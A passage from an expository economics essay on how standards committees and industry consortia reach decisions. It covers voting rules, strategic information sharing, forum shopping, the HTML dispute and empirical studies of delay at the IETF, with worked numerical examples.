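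Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experimental test in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put people in groups of three or six, gave each a private clue, and paid them 50 cents for a correct group decision and 5 cents for a wrong one. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence. But larger groups made fewer wrongful convictions, contrary to the theory.

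When the groups held a straw poll first, over 90% of members revealed their clue truthfully, and at least 84% then voted in line with the poll. The poll reduced one type of error and left the other unchanged. Every member of a group earned the same amount from the group's decision, so nobody had a reason to lie. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a committee of rival manufacturers would behave.

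Suppose one of our five members is more cautious than the rest and wants favourable evidence from four members instead of three. Under unanimity, the cautious member can insist on this. Another member with unfavourable evidence then has a reason to report it as favourable, because the false report matters only when three others have favourable evidence, and in that case everyone but the cautious member wants to approve. In their survey *Decision-making in Committees*, Li and Suen (2009) report Coughlan's finding that when members' preferences are known to differ, no voting rule makes them reveal everything.

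### How conflict coarsens what members report

In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen (2001) study members whose evidence varies in strength, rather than being just favourable or unfavourable. They prove that if members' preferences differ, nobody will report the exact strength of their evidence. Members can convey at most a broad category, such as yes or no.

To see why, suppose two members each have private evidence about a draft and score that evidence anywhere from −10 to 10, with all scores equally likely. The lenient member values the draft at the sum of the two scores plus 1, and the strict member values it at the sum minus 1. Both value having no standard at 0.

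Suppose a strict member and a lenient member each announce a score for a draft, and the strict member vetoes any draft with a total below 1. The lenient member wants to pass every draft with a total above −1, so adds 2 to the true score. The strict member learns to subtract 2, the lenient member responds by adding 4, and before long the strict member can't infer the true score from the announced one.

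A plain vote limits how far anyone can exaggerate. If the draft needs both votes, each member votes yes above a cut-off that takes account of what the other's yes would mean. The cut-offs t₁ (lenient) and t₂ (strict) satisfy

t₁ + (10 + t₂)/2 + 1 = 0 and t₂ + (10 + t₁)/2 − 1 = 0,

so t₁ is about −5.3 and t₂ about −1.3. If each member decided alone, the cut-offs would be −1 and 1. Voting together has doubled the gap between them from 2 points to 4, because each adjusts to offset the other's bias. Li and colleagues find the same effect in their model.

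The vote sometimes gives a result that neither member wants. A draft with scores of −2 and −1 passes, although both would be better off without it, and a draft with scores of −6 and 10 fails, although both would like it. Voting gives the committee an average value of 2.90, compared with 3.33 if both members reported truthfully and 2.48 if either decided alone. Even with conflicting interests, the vote captures about half of what the members could gain by pooling their evidence. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that a committee decides better for its average member than any single member would.

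Members whose interests are closer can use finer categories, for example by grading a draft from 1 to 10. Repeated votes also convey more than a single vote, because each round reveals something about the members' evidence. Li and Suen add that moderately harmful delay can make members more honest, because exaggerating risks another round. Delay can also help by weeding out poor proposals, as in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

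### Specialists who each judge one part of the draft

On many committees, members cannot judge the whole draft. Moldovanu and Shi's *Search Committees* (2010) lists technical standards committees among the bodies where specialists decide together. In their model, complete drafts arrive one after another, each member cares about every aspect of a draft but most about one, and approval must be unanimous. The published version, *Specialization and partisanship in committee search* (2013), compares committees where everyone sees all the scores with committees where each specialist sees only one score.

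Suppose one specialist judges a draft's acoustics and another judges its electronics. Each aspect's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each specialist loses 1 point for every draft they examine. The degree of conflict is the weight that specialists put on their own aspect, from 50% (no conflict) to 100%. In the private case, a specialist's cut-off applies to the score for their own aspect. In the public case, it applies to their weighted score for the whole draft, and this cut-off also equals their expected payoff.

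| Weight on own aspect | Private: cut-off | Private: expected payoff | Private: average number of drafts | Public: cut-off and expected payoff | Public: average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.8 | 74.4 | 8.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |
| 75% | 70.1 | 73.9 | 11.2 | 74.4 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 72.9 | 72.9 | 13.6 | 72.9 | 13.6 |

More conflict leaves the committee worse off whether scores are private or public. When scores are private, it makes each specialist stricter. An acoustics expert who cares little about electronics gains less from knowing that the electronics expert approved the draft, and so holds out for better acoustics. When scores are public, more conflict makes members more lenient. They agree on fewer drafts, which lengthens the search, so they lower their demands to shorten it.

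A committee that seems to have high standards may therefore just be divided. The specialists also turn down drafts that are excellent in one respect and weak in another, even when two generalists would accept them, and they accept some balanced but unexceptional drafts that generalists would reject. Publishing the test results helps in the example when conflict is low, but the advantage shrinks as conflict grows and disappears when members care only about their own aspect. The advantage also depends on each specialist being able to read the other's results without effort. If judging both aspects takes twice as much effort as judging one, Moldovanu and Shi find that the specialists do better.

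Some experimental evidence supports unanimity in this kind of search. Mak, Seale and colleagues (2018), in *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees*, had groups of three choose from a series of options. Unanimity served the groups best both when members' preferences were unrelated and when they were identical. With identical preferences the voting rule should have made no difference, but people tended to settle too early, and needing all three votes slowed them down. The groups were small and chose among ready-made options, conditions in which theory also favours unanimity.

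### Who bothers to study the draft

Reading a long draft properly takes days, and everyone on the committee benefits from one member's work. Gerling and colleagues describe a simple model in which two members therefore do worse than one. Suppose studying a draft reveals for certain whether it is sound, this knowledge is worth €10,000 to each member, and the work costs €4,000. One person deciding alone would always study the draft. With two members, there is an equilibrium in which each skips the work 40% of the time, hoping the other will do it, so 16% of the time nobody studies it.

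The approval threshold affects how often one member's vote decides the outcome. Suppose again that members who study a draft judge it correctly 70% of the time, and compare three rules that each require ten more yes votes than no votes. When the draft is sound, one member's vote is decisive 4% of the time if all ten members must approve, 19% if 15 of 20 must, and 13% if 20 of 30 must. The evidence behind a bare pass is equally strong under all three rules, but members have the most reason to study under the 15-of-20 rule, whose 75% threshold is close to their own accuracy.

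This idea underlies the main result of Persico (2004), *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*. A large required majority can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough. Gerling and colleagues explain that the best threshold is never much higher than the members' accuracy, however much they fear approving a bad draft. If experts in a young field are right only 60% of the time, a three-quarters rule is too demanding, and the committee would do better with more members and a lower threshold. However, Persico assumes that the committee's designer can add members at will, while standards bodies often struggle to fill the seats they have. Persico also assumes that members do not talk before voting.

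Li and Suen offer a different argument for caution. If members are keen to approve a draft from the start, they have little reason to study it, because they will probably approve it anyway. Requiring somewhat stronger evidence than they would want gives them a reason to look for it, but requiring too much discourages them from looking.

### Who turns up

In these models someone picks the committee, but most members of a standards committee volunteer, and the cost of taking part determines who does. Suppose that dropping the backup battery from the smoke alarm standard would save ten manufacturers €500,000 each and cost two million households €5 each. The households would lose €10 million in total, twice what the manufacturers would gain. If attending meetings for three years costs €60,000, a manufacturer should send someone if doing so raises the chance of dropping the clause by at least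 12 percentage points, while a household with only €5 at stake would not spend even an afternoon on it.

A consumer organisation could represent all the households, but a household that pays nothing towards it benefits as much as one that pays. Committees are therefore likely to be short of users and public-interest members even when nobody tries to exclude them. They also lose what these people know. Manufacturers can say exactly what a battery costs, but they may not know how many people remove it to stop the alarm chirping.

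Balance rules that limit each category's share of the seats cannot ensure that every group takes part. They also classify members by interest, which only partly matches what those members know. A hotel chain that buys thousands of alarms counts as a user, but it may want cheap alarms as much as the manufacturers do and know little about how families use them.

Paying public-interest members would cover the cost of attending, but they would still be as tempted as anyone else to leave the reading to others. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) studies payments that get committee members to inform themselves, and finds that the best committee is small but always has more than one member. A standards body with a limited budget might therefore do better to pay two or three people to study a draft thoroughly than to cover travel for ten.

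Uninformed members can be useful when an interested party might try to buy votes. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, whoever sets up the committee does best to include some of them, because they make the committee more expensive to capture. This supports putting lay members on committees where one firm has a lot at stake, though in a Condorcet vote the same people would make the committee less accurate.

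Whether a committee should also want members with opposed interests depends on whether it needs them to gather evidence or to share what they already have. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* similarly finds that more diverse preferences lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. In Li and Suen's model, by contrast, members already have their evidence and have to be persuaded to share it, so a balanced committee of extremists is acceptable to many different people but gives poor advice. In that model, someone who wants good advice and already has one biased member should add a second whose views lie between their own and that member's.

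Opposed interests on a smoke alarm committee are probably most useful when the tests have not yet been run and everyone will see the results. The manufacturers and the consumer organisation would each look into what the other would rather leave untested. Opposed interests do more harm when the evidence is a firm's private record of complaints, which the other members cannot check. The committee would then learn more from an engineer who has worked with such records and has no stake in the battery clause.

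## Formal standards bodies and industry consortia

A firm that dislikes a committee's members or rules can often take its proposal to another standards body or found a consortium with like-minded firms. In *Governing the Anti-commons*, Simcoe (2013) notes that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 standards bodies in 2003. Competition between bodies complicates the complaint about consensus, because a body that makes approval harder may lose its best proposals to a more lenient one.

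### How consortia differ from formal bodies

Formal bodies belong to an official hierarchy, which runs from ISO and IEC down to the developers that national bodies such as ANSI accredit. Consortia are outside it. Simcoe separates large consortia that maintain a whole platform, such as the IETF and W3C, from small ones that promote a single standard, such as Bluetooth.

| | Formal body | Large consortium | Single-standard consortium |
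|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | ISO, CEN, IEEE | W3C, IETF | Bluetooth, USB, HDMI |
| Membership | open to interested parties, or to national bodies | open, often for a fee | a few founders, with other firms as adopters |
| Decisions | consensus, then a ballot | usually consensus | usually the founders |
| Appeals | compulsory for ANSI-accredited bodies | under the consortium's own rules | under the founders' contract |
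| Patents | usually a promise of "reasonable" terms | varies; W3C requires free licences | often fixed in advance |
| Cost of taking part | fees, travel and often the price of the text | membership or meeting fees | dues that rise with influence |

Many consortia sell membership in tiers. According to Standards Law's *Standards Governance Structures*, firms in the top tier usually pay the highest dues, sit on the governing board and approve specifications. Firms in lower tiers may do technical work without a vote on how the consortium is run. In smaller consortia, founders sometimes keep their board seats as long as they remain members.

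Consortia often set more specific patent licensing terms than formal bodies do. Bluetooth manufacturers license their essential patents to each other for free. HDMI's founders charged 15 cents per device, or 5 cents if the manufacturer displayed the logo. Most formal bodies ask patent holders only to promise fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and firms often go to court over what that promise means.

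The two kinds of organisation overlap. W3C defines consensus more strictly than ISO does, because one sustained objection can prevent it. The consortium that licensed DVD copy protection had even more elaborate voting rules. Film companies held six of its 12 board seats, and electronics and computer firms held three each, but on some matters a proposal needed separate support from each of the three industries. Compte and Jehiel recommend this kind of rule for groups with opposed interests. However, firms within each industry reportedly voted in a fixed order and could see the earlier votes, so a firm might follow the others instead of using its own judgement.

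Formal bodies sometimes approve texts they did not write. ISO has a process for outside groups that want to turn a finished specification into an international standard. When Sun submitted its Java programming language, Microsoft complained, partly because Sun wanted to keep control of the trademarks and licensing. Observers later accused Microsoft of abusing ISO's process to win approval for its Office Open XML document formats.

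Firms that will use a standard often don't take part in the open committee that writes it. Simcoe cites a study by Weiss and Sirbu, which found that only 71 of the 245 firms implementing an Ethernet standard had attended the technical meetings.

### How a sponsor chooses where to go

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, explain how the sponsor of a proposal chooses a body to endorse it. A body friendly to the sponsor is more likely to approve the proposal, but its approval is less likely to persuade users. The sponsor therefore looks for the friendliest body whose approval users will still act on.

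Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) set out the basic model in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. A standard is worth

U = a + b + c

to its users, who adopt it if they expect U to be at least zero. Everyone can see a, the proposal's appeal compared with the alternatives. Its hidden merit, b, is unknown to both the sponsor and the users, but the body discovers it by studying the proposal. The sponsor's concessions, such as cheap patent licences, are worth c to users and reduce the sponsor's profit, π(c).

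Bodies differ in the weight α that they give to the sponsor's profit. A body with α = 0 cares only about users. In general, a body endorses the proposal if

a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0.

It therefore endorses any proposal whose hidden merit b is above a cut-off b*. Users see the endorsement but not b, so they adopt the standard only if a + c plus the average b of endorsed proposals is at least zero. Knowing this, the sponsor chooses α and c to maximize the probability of endorsement times π(c).

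Suppose hidden merit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and the sponsor's profit is 4 − c²/4, where c is its concession. A proposal has a visible appeal of −9, perhaps because switching to it is expensive. With a concession of 2, the sponsor's profit is 3, and users will adopt the proposal if they expect an average hidden merit of at least 7. If a body approves everything above 4, the proposals it approves have an average hidden merit of 7. The body's α is 1, because −9 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 0. The chance of endorsement is 60%, so the sponsor's expected profit is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

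A friendlier body, with α = 1.5, would approve any proposal above 2.5. The proposals it approved would have an average merit of only 6.25, so users would ignore its endorsement. A stricter body, with α = 0.5, would approve only proposals above 5.5. Users would trust it, but the chance of endorsement would fall to 45% and the sponsor's expected profit to 1.35.

The best concession here is c = 2. Each extra point of concession lowers the average merit users require by one point. The cut-off can then fall by two points, which raises the chance of endorsement by 20 percentage points. At c = 2, the gain from conceding slightly more equals the profit the sponsor would give up by doing so.

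The table shows the sponsor's best choices for this proposal and for a stronger and a weaker one.

| Visible appeal a | Concession c | Body's weight on the sponsor α | Cut-off b* | Chance of endorsement | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 90% | 3.1 |
| −9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 60% | 1.8 |
| −11 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 6.7 | 33% | 0.7 |

Sponsors with weaker proposals need approval from stricter bodies and have to concede more. Sponsors with strong proposals don't need a demanding formal body's approval, so a standard from a friendly consortium may be better than one from the formal body. Comparing the two bodies' standards would therefore not show how strictness affects a given proposal.

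In each of these cases, the sponsor concedes just enough to make adoption worthwhile on average, so users' expected gain is zero. In the middle row, users gain only if hidden merit is above 7, so half of the endorsed proposals leave them worse off. Even so, Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when standards are mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduces welfare when standards are attractive.

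In the basic model, the sponsor has only one attempt at endorsement. In *Fear of Rejection*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) find conditions under which a seller applies first to a demanding certifier that does not disclose rejections, and to a more lenient one if rejected. An endorsement from a lenient body is then harder to interpret, because another body may have already rejected the proposal.

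### Testing the model on 59 bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 59 standards bodies, nearly all in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They gave each body a friendliness score from 0 to 4, with one point for each of these features:

- It was a special interest group, which typically promotes its members' technology.
- All its members were companies.
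- It approved standards by simple majority.
- It was founded after 1995.

A second score, from 0 to 2, measured the concessions the body required, based on its patent licensing rules and whether members had to accept its decisions in disputes. As the model predicts, friendlier bodies required fewer concessions. The correlation between the scores was −0.53, and the relationship remained after controls for the type of technology.

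34% of the bodies used a simple majority, 27% a supermajority and 13% consensus. The researchers could not find the voting rule for the rest. Among bodies with a known rule, just over half required more than a simple majority.

Only two of the four features, being a special interest group and having only corporate members, were consistently significant predictors of concessions by themselves. The voting rule was not. The bodies that used consensus were also older than most, so it is hard to separate the effect of consensus from that of age. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of who runs a body than about the effect of its voting rule.

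The sample was also small for some comparisons. The five or so bodies with binding dispute resolution (9% of the sample) had an average friendliness score of 0.4, against 1.6 for the others. The sample may not be representative, because it left out bodies that had already failed and the researchers found the rest through lists and referrals.

The model also predicts that better proposals go to friendlier bodies. Chiao and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they used the maturity of each body's technical field. ISO gives every project a stage code, from 0 for a preliminary idea to 99 for a withdrawn standard, and they averaged these codes across the field. Friendlier bodies did tend to work in more mature fields. Chiao and colleagues argue that proposals in such fields are more attractive because experience has settled many technical doubts. That is plausible, but the measure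 doesn't assess a particular body's texts, and a field of vague standards could score as highly as a field of excellent ones.

The average body shared its field with about 14 others, and the link between friendliness and concessions was stronger where there were more rivals. In an extension of the model, when rivals are few, a friendly body may demand large concessions to persuade users to accept a weak proposal, while a strict body may ask for little in order to attract strong proposals.

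### When prices align the members' votes

Lerner and Tirole treat a standards body as a single judge. Spulber (2016), in *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, instead models members who vote on a standard and then trade with each other. Suppliers sell parts to producers, who sell finished goods to distributors. A standard can raise one group's costs and another's benefits, yet in the basic model every group votes for the standard with the greatest total value.

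Producers can have reason to vote for a better protocol even when it raises their assembly costs. Suppose an alarm built to one protocol is worth €20 to buyers and costs €8 to assemble, and its parts cost €6 to make. A better protocol raises the value to €23 and the assembly cost to €10. The surplus per alarm rises from €6 to €7, which brings more firms into the market. If each extra thousand alarms brings in firms whose costs are a third of a euro higher at each of the three stages, output rises from 6,000 to 7,000. The price of an alarm rises from €18 to €20.67, and the price of its parts from €8 to €8.33. A producer's margin over the price of parts grows by €2.33, which is more than the extra €2 of assembly cost.

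If one group is scarce enough to limit output, its members capture the gains from a better standard and vote for it. The other groups gain nothing either way, but Spulber assumes they also vote for the better standard. Without this assumption, members of those groups with a small private reason to prefer the worse standard could outvote the scarce group.

The result weakens when members of the same group disagree, for instance because half the producers have factories suited to one protocol and half to the other. Prices compensate producers as a group but do not transfer money between producers. Spulber shows that a majority of each group still supports the better standard. If only one of three equal groups is split, the better standard gets at least five-sixths of the votes. If all three are split, it may get little more than half, so a two-thirds rule could block it.

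When only patent holders vote, they can choose the worse standard. Suppose the better of two standards would earn €110 million in royalties, shared equally among five firms, and the worse one €100 million, shared equally among four. Two of the firms own patents in both. Those two would each get €22 million from the better standard and €25 million from the worse one, so the worse standard wins by four votes to three. A rule requiring five of the seven votes would prevent this. Letting the manufacturers who pay the royalties vote would also help, since in the model they prefer the better standard.

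Spulber concludes that the outcome can be efficient without final consumers taking part. If so, a consortium of producers alone may choose standards as well as an open committee does. But this depends on buyers recognising quality and paying for it. A household cannot easily tell whether a smoke alarm will work in a real fire, so its producer may earn no more for a better one. The conclusion is more convincing for a charging cable, which the buyer can test by plugging it in. Spulber's conclusion is also hard to check, because nobody can see how the rejected standards would have performed in the market.

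### Do consortia write better specifications faster?

Formal bodies have been slow. The IEC reported in 1991 that its standards took an average of 87 months to develop. Simcoe describes how competition from consortia put pressure on established bodies, several of which simplified their procedures. By 1999, the IEC was reporting that a fifth of its standards took less than three years.

A consortium can save time by leaving out firms that would rather have no standard. A dominant firm may join a rival's project to delay it by repeatedly proposing amendments and disputing procedure. Rules that guarantee everyone a hearing make such a firm hard to stop.

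However, consortia appear faster partly because their work is timed from a later point. The founders of USB, Bluetooth and HDMI agreed on specifications and licensing terms before they released anything, so the hardest bargaining took place earlier and in private. Forming the group can take time too. Standards Law describes two rival technology companies that, in the early 2000s, spent more than a year negotiating an agreement of over 30 pages before they could collaborate on specifications. Newer standard-form agreements have cut such negotiations to days.

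Consortia also tend to form among firms that already agree. Five alarm manufacturers that use the same radio protocol would probably write a standard quickly in any organisation. A fair test would compare how both kinds of body handle similar disputes, but this is difficult because firms can choose which kind to use.

There is even less evidence on quality. A consortium's first draft often comes from one or two firms that have already built the technology, so it is likely to work. Those firms also benefit from a text that fits their existing products, while competitors may have to redesign theirs. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, those firms control the draft, and everyone else can either accept it or go without a standard.

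### Two versions of HTML

Two rival organisations both wrote the standard for HTML, the language of web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) used a consensus process close to that of a formal standards body, though neither organisation was officially one. The Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) came from the browser industry and let a single editor make the final decisions.

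In the early 2000s, W3C regarded HTML as finished and was working on a successor, XHTML 2, which was cleaner and stricter but incompatible with existing web pages. *HTML5 for Web Designers* describes XHTML 2 as a disaster. WHATWG formed in 2004 in response to these plans and to W3C's slow pace, according to a news report that Tsai (2019) quotes in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C*. W3C's mistake was writing a demanding specification that browser developers did not want, rather than the usual one of diluting a text to win votes.

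In 2007, W3C took WHATWG's work as the starting point for its HTML5, but the two organisations later diverged over procedure. Tumath's *Operation convergence* (2013) explains that W3C would not make HTML5 a final standard until at least two browser engines had implemented every part of it. WHATWG announced in 2011 that it would stop numbering versions and keep a "living standard" that it could change at any time.

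The living standard let the text keep up with browsers but made it less precise. Two assessors who test the same browser a month apart may be applying different requirements. LWN quotes a reader who asked how anyone could write a test suite for such a document. LWN also warned that web developers might have to work around differences between the two versions. Lawson, who worked for the browser maker Opera, thought in *On HTML5 vs Living Standard, W3C vs WHATWG* that this was not a big problem for most of them, because the differences mainly affected unfinished features.

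People who did not make browsers could comment on WHATWG's text, but they could not vote to overrule its editor, Ian Hickson. Tumath lists four features, including the "time" and "main" elements, on which Hickson's insistence caused controversy. Microsoft did not take part at first. One of its browser architects turned down an invitation because WHATWG had no patent policy to guarantee free use of its specifications. WHATWG did not adopt one until 2017.

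The browser makers largely won the dispute over HTML. Under a memorandum between W3C and WHATWG (W3C 2019), HTML is developed mainly at WHATWG, and W3C contributes comments and endorses dated snapshots. W3C said at the time that two competing specifications were "generally harmful for the community". The first snapshot became a W3C Recommendation in January 2021, after seven months in its final stages. Web developers now have one specification, and testers can cite fixed versions of it.

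WHATWG produced the more useful specification, but its success is weak evidence that excluding people generally improves specifications. The firms behind it also made the browsers, so they could implement their decisions themselves, while a consortium without that power would have had to persuade others to do so.

### Disagreement at the adoption stage

Defenders of open committees reply that if a standard needs a firm's cooperation, leaving the firm out only delays the dispute until the consortium asks it to adopt the standard. Microsoft, for example, adopted Java but tied it to technologies that worked closely with Windows, which threatened to split the language into incompatible versions. Rival consortia can also finish their specifications quickly and then block each other in a formal body, as happened with ultra-wideband.

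Suppose a consortium needs one year to write a standard that has a 60% chance of wide adoption, and a formal body needs three years but has a 90% chance. If the standard loses a share d of its value with each year of delay, the consortium does better when

0.6(1 − d) > 0.9(1 − d)³,

which means that d has to be above 18%, a rate that only fast-moving technologies such as AI are likely to reach.

Some consortia write a specification privately and then take it to a formal body for approval. Simcoe says this has become common in some technology sectors. Private drafting limits rent-seeking and free-riding, and the formal process can then add legitimacy. But by the time of the formal review, the founders may have built products, which gives them a larger vested interest in keeping the text as it is. Outsiders can still vote against it, but they have lost the chance to influence its basic design.

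The reply is strongest when an excluded firm can undermine the standard by refusing to use it. Maggi and Morelli find that the case for unanimity is also strongest then. The reply offers little to people without that power. If manufacturers and landlords wrote the smoke alarm standard without consulting tenants, the tenants could not reopen the debate by refusing to use it, because the landlords would choose the alarms.

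## What studies of real committees have found

Researchers know much more about how long standards committees take than about how good their standards are. Standards bodies date every draft, so anyone with access to the archive can measure delay. Influence is harder to study, because a firm that gets its way may have had the better proposal. Measuring quality would require grading the finished texts, which very few people have tried.

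### Commercial interest and delay at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), the most detailed study of delay, follows the IETF as the internet changed from a research network into a business. The share of working group participants who came from private-sector organisations rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

Simcoe begins with a model that differs from a war of attrition in that proposals improve over time and a sponsor can make concessions to win votes. In each round, the members pay to take part, work on their proposals and vote on the best one, which passes only if everyone consents. All members gain from higher quality, but the winning sponsor gains extra. Some delay is worthwhile because a better proposal may turn up, but conflict makes the members wait too long, since each hopes that the better proposal will be their own.

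In a simple version with two members, either may have the best proposal in a given round. The proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and each round costs each member 2. If the members care only about quality, they should accept anything above 80, because with a proposal of 80 in hand, another round would bring an average gain of 2, which just covers its cost. They need five rounds on average and adopt a standard with an average quality of 90, which is worth 80 to each of them after costs.

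Suppose the winner gets 15 more than the standard's quality, the loser gets 15 less, and concessions are impossible. The loser will agree only if the quality is at least 15 above the value of carrying on, which raises the cut-off to 90. Average quality rises to 95, but the search takes ten rounds, and the result is worth only 75 to each member.

In this example, conflict therefore produces a better standard, though both members would have preferred to get the worse one sooner. Concessions can shorten the wait, and a cheap patent licence does so without changing the text. But a concession may be a technical defect, such as an unnecessary option. If a sponsor wins the last vote by adding an option that lowers a draft's quality from 85 to 75, the committee adopts a standard it would have rejected without the conflict. Simcoe therefore predicts that conflict causes delay, but warns that the link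 between conflict and quality could be weak.

Simcoe tested the prediction about delay on 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once. The groups published 1,053 of them as proposed standards and 553 as informational or experimental documents, which set no standard. Most of the rest expired. The proposed standards took 774 days on average, and the other published documents took 595.

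Simcoe compared how much commercial participation slowed standards with how much it slowed the documents that set no standard. Both go through the same review, often in the same groups, but firms have little reason to fight over the documents that set no standard. The comparison therefore helps rule out reasons unrelated to conflict that commercial groups might be slow, such as harder engineering or a busy chair. Simcoe measured participation as the share of commercial email domains on a group's mailing list in the year before the group received the draft.

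In the main estimate, which uses 1,166 published documents, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days. Participation grew by 30 points, so the total comes to almost eight months. The journal version, *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), also attributes the slowdown to conflicts that commercialisation created. The 2010 version gives several alternative estimates:

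| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Total for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 7.7 months |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 6.7 months |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 5.3 months |
| Adjusted for the authors' original intention | 12.3 | 12.1 months |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 4.1 months |

Some authors start writing a standard, meet resistance and settle for a document with a lower status. To adjust for this, Simcoe used requirement words in the first draft, such as "must" and "shall", to estimate which kind of document they had intended to write.

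Much of the main estimate comes from the comparison documents taking less time. For each extra point of commercial participation, standards took 4.5 days longer, while the other documents took 3.3 days less. The total delay is eight months if standards would also have sped up without the conflict, but closer to four and a half months if they would have taken the same time as before.

The pattern across technologies supports Simcoe's explanation. The effect was largest, at up to 11.7 days per point, for standards close to the applications people use, where firms were launching new products, and was around zero in some other areas. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to the comparison documents, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that academic and non-profit authors have less to offer in a compromise because they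 cannot trade patent licences or favours on other committees. The five-month estimate is less secure, because it shrinks to three months and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison is within working groups.

This is good evidence that vested interest slows a committee. But it comes from one organisation with one way of reaching decisions, so it cannot show whether committees would have been faster under a different approval threshold.

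### Later delays and abandoned proposals

The IETF has become much slower since then. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The documents did not get longer. They cited more earlier work and contained more requirements per page, but neither change was strongly correlated with the time they took.

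Most of the delay occurs in the working groups. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) found that the sampled documents, all approved that year, took an average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. Members negotiate during that stage, but they also do the engineering.

Commercial participation probably explains only part of this later slowdown, because it was already above 80% in 2001. At 7.8 days per percentage point, even a rise from 80% to 100% would add only 156 days, while the median grew by 701. The effect of each point may have increased, as Simcoe found it did during the earlier period. McQuistin and colleagues also report that authors now exchange emails with more people, and that documents that take longer go through more drafts.

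Publication times also leave out proposals that are never published. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, studied 16,000 IETF proposals, of which 24% were published. They estimate that 60% of the proposals could have been published, and that their authors abandoned about two-thirds of those.

These estimates come from a model in which authors do not know at first whether their idea can win consensus. If it can, each revision has about a 17% chance of producing a breakthrough that proves it, so authors who give up after three revisions have only a 43% chance of finding out. Authors learn faster if they are more experienced or if their proposals attract more emails. Learning is fastest when a moderate share of those emails comes from companies.

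"Publishable" here means able to win consensus, so an abandoned idea was not necessarily technically good. Nobody can observe whether the idea would have passed, so the two-thirds figure depends on the model. Still, a comparison of consensus with other procedures should count both the proposals that authors drop because agreement takes too much work and the delay to those that survive.

### Which firms take part and which ones win

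Weiss and Sirbu (1990) used statistical analysis to study how voluntary committees choose between technologies. *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2009) cites their study among those that highlight market power and patents as sources of influence. It also cites Leiponen's finding that firms have more influence over formal standards when they are connected to other firms through industry consortia.

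Such results do not show that committees ignore technical merit. If large firms backed the better technology in 70% of disputes and always won, size would predict every outcome, yet the committee would still choose the better technology more often than a coin toss would. To separate the effects of size and merit, researchers would need an assessment of the rival technologies that did not depend on which one won.

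Bar and Leiponen studied an earlier stage, when firms decide which committees to join. They used data from 3GPP, the international partnership that writes specifications for mobile networks. 3GPP had 338 members in 2000, but only 62 firms supported any of its drafting committees, which meant sharing responsibility for the text. Bar and Leiponen followed 44 firms between 2000 and 2003 as they decided whether to support each of 62 committees on radio access.

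In their model, a firm that joins a committee gains from the project itself and from the contacts it makes. Working with a new partner takes effort, but the partner's own contacts come with no extra effort. If a firm joins four others and has already worked with one of them, it has to build three new relationships, which may put it one introduction away from many more firms.

The firms did behave as if they valued these indirect contacts. They were more likely to join when their technology differed from the proposing firm's and when they had fewer ties to that firm through other consortia. They also preferred committees with members from different parts of the industry. Bar and Leiponen conclude that most firms join to access knowledge they lack, and that competition between owners of similar patents matters less. Only 18 firms had declared essential patents in the 2005 database used in the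 study.

This is a good sign for the pooling of knowledge, since members with different technologies are less likely to rely on the same source. However, the study measured who volunteered to draft, not influence or quality. A firm could leave the drafting to others and still contest the text at meetings of the larger working group, which Bar and Leiponen's data would not show.

### Are private safety standards too lenient?

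Studies of communications standards provide little evidence about stringency, because compatibility usually depends on whether products follow the same specification, not on how demanding it is. A lax safety standard, however, can leave people exposed to injury even if every manufacturer complies.

In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compares private and government safety standards in four paired case studies, including grain elevators, woodstoves and aviation. Cheit questions both parts of the common belief that private standards are too lenient and government ones too severe.

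Cheit cites George Eads and Peter Reuter's hypothesis that private bodies "water down" their safety standards to appease potential dissenters. A firm that dislikes a standard can leave the committee and ignore the result, so the committee weakens the standard to keep the firm from leaving. Large firms should have the most power to weaken standards, since their departure would do the most damage.

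Cheit replies that for many products, leaving is not a realistic threat. American gas utilities generally would not install an appliance unless the American Gas Association's laboratories had certified it. Retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, and cities put the standards of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation, into their building codes. A gas stove manufacturer that left the committee would then have trouble selling its stoves.

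The threat also matters less to some bodies than to others. A trade association needs its members to stay, but at least half of the 20 largest private standards bodies in the United States were professional or independent organisations. Some of their standards were arguably too strict. The federal workplace safety agency damaged its reputation by adopting private standards wholesale and enforcing them almost indiscriminately, including ones for toilet seats and stepladders. This does not show that private standards were strict about serious hazards, since a body that is strict about stepladders may still be lax about explosions.

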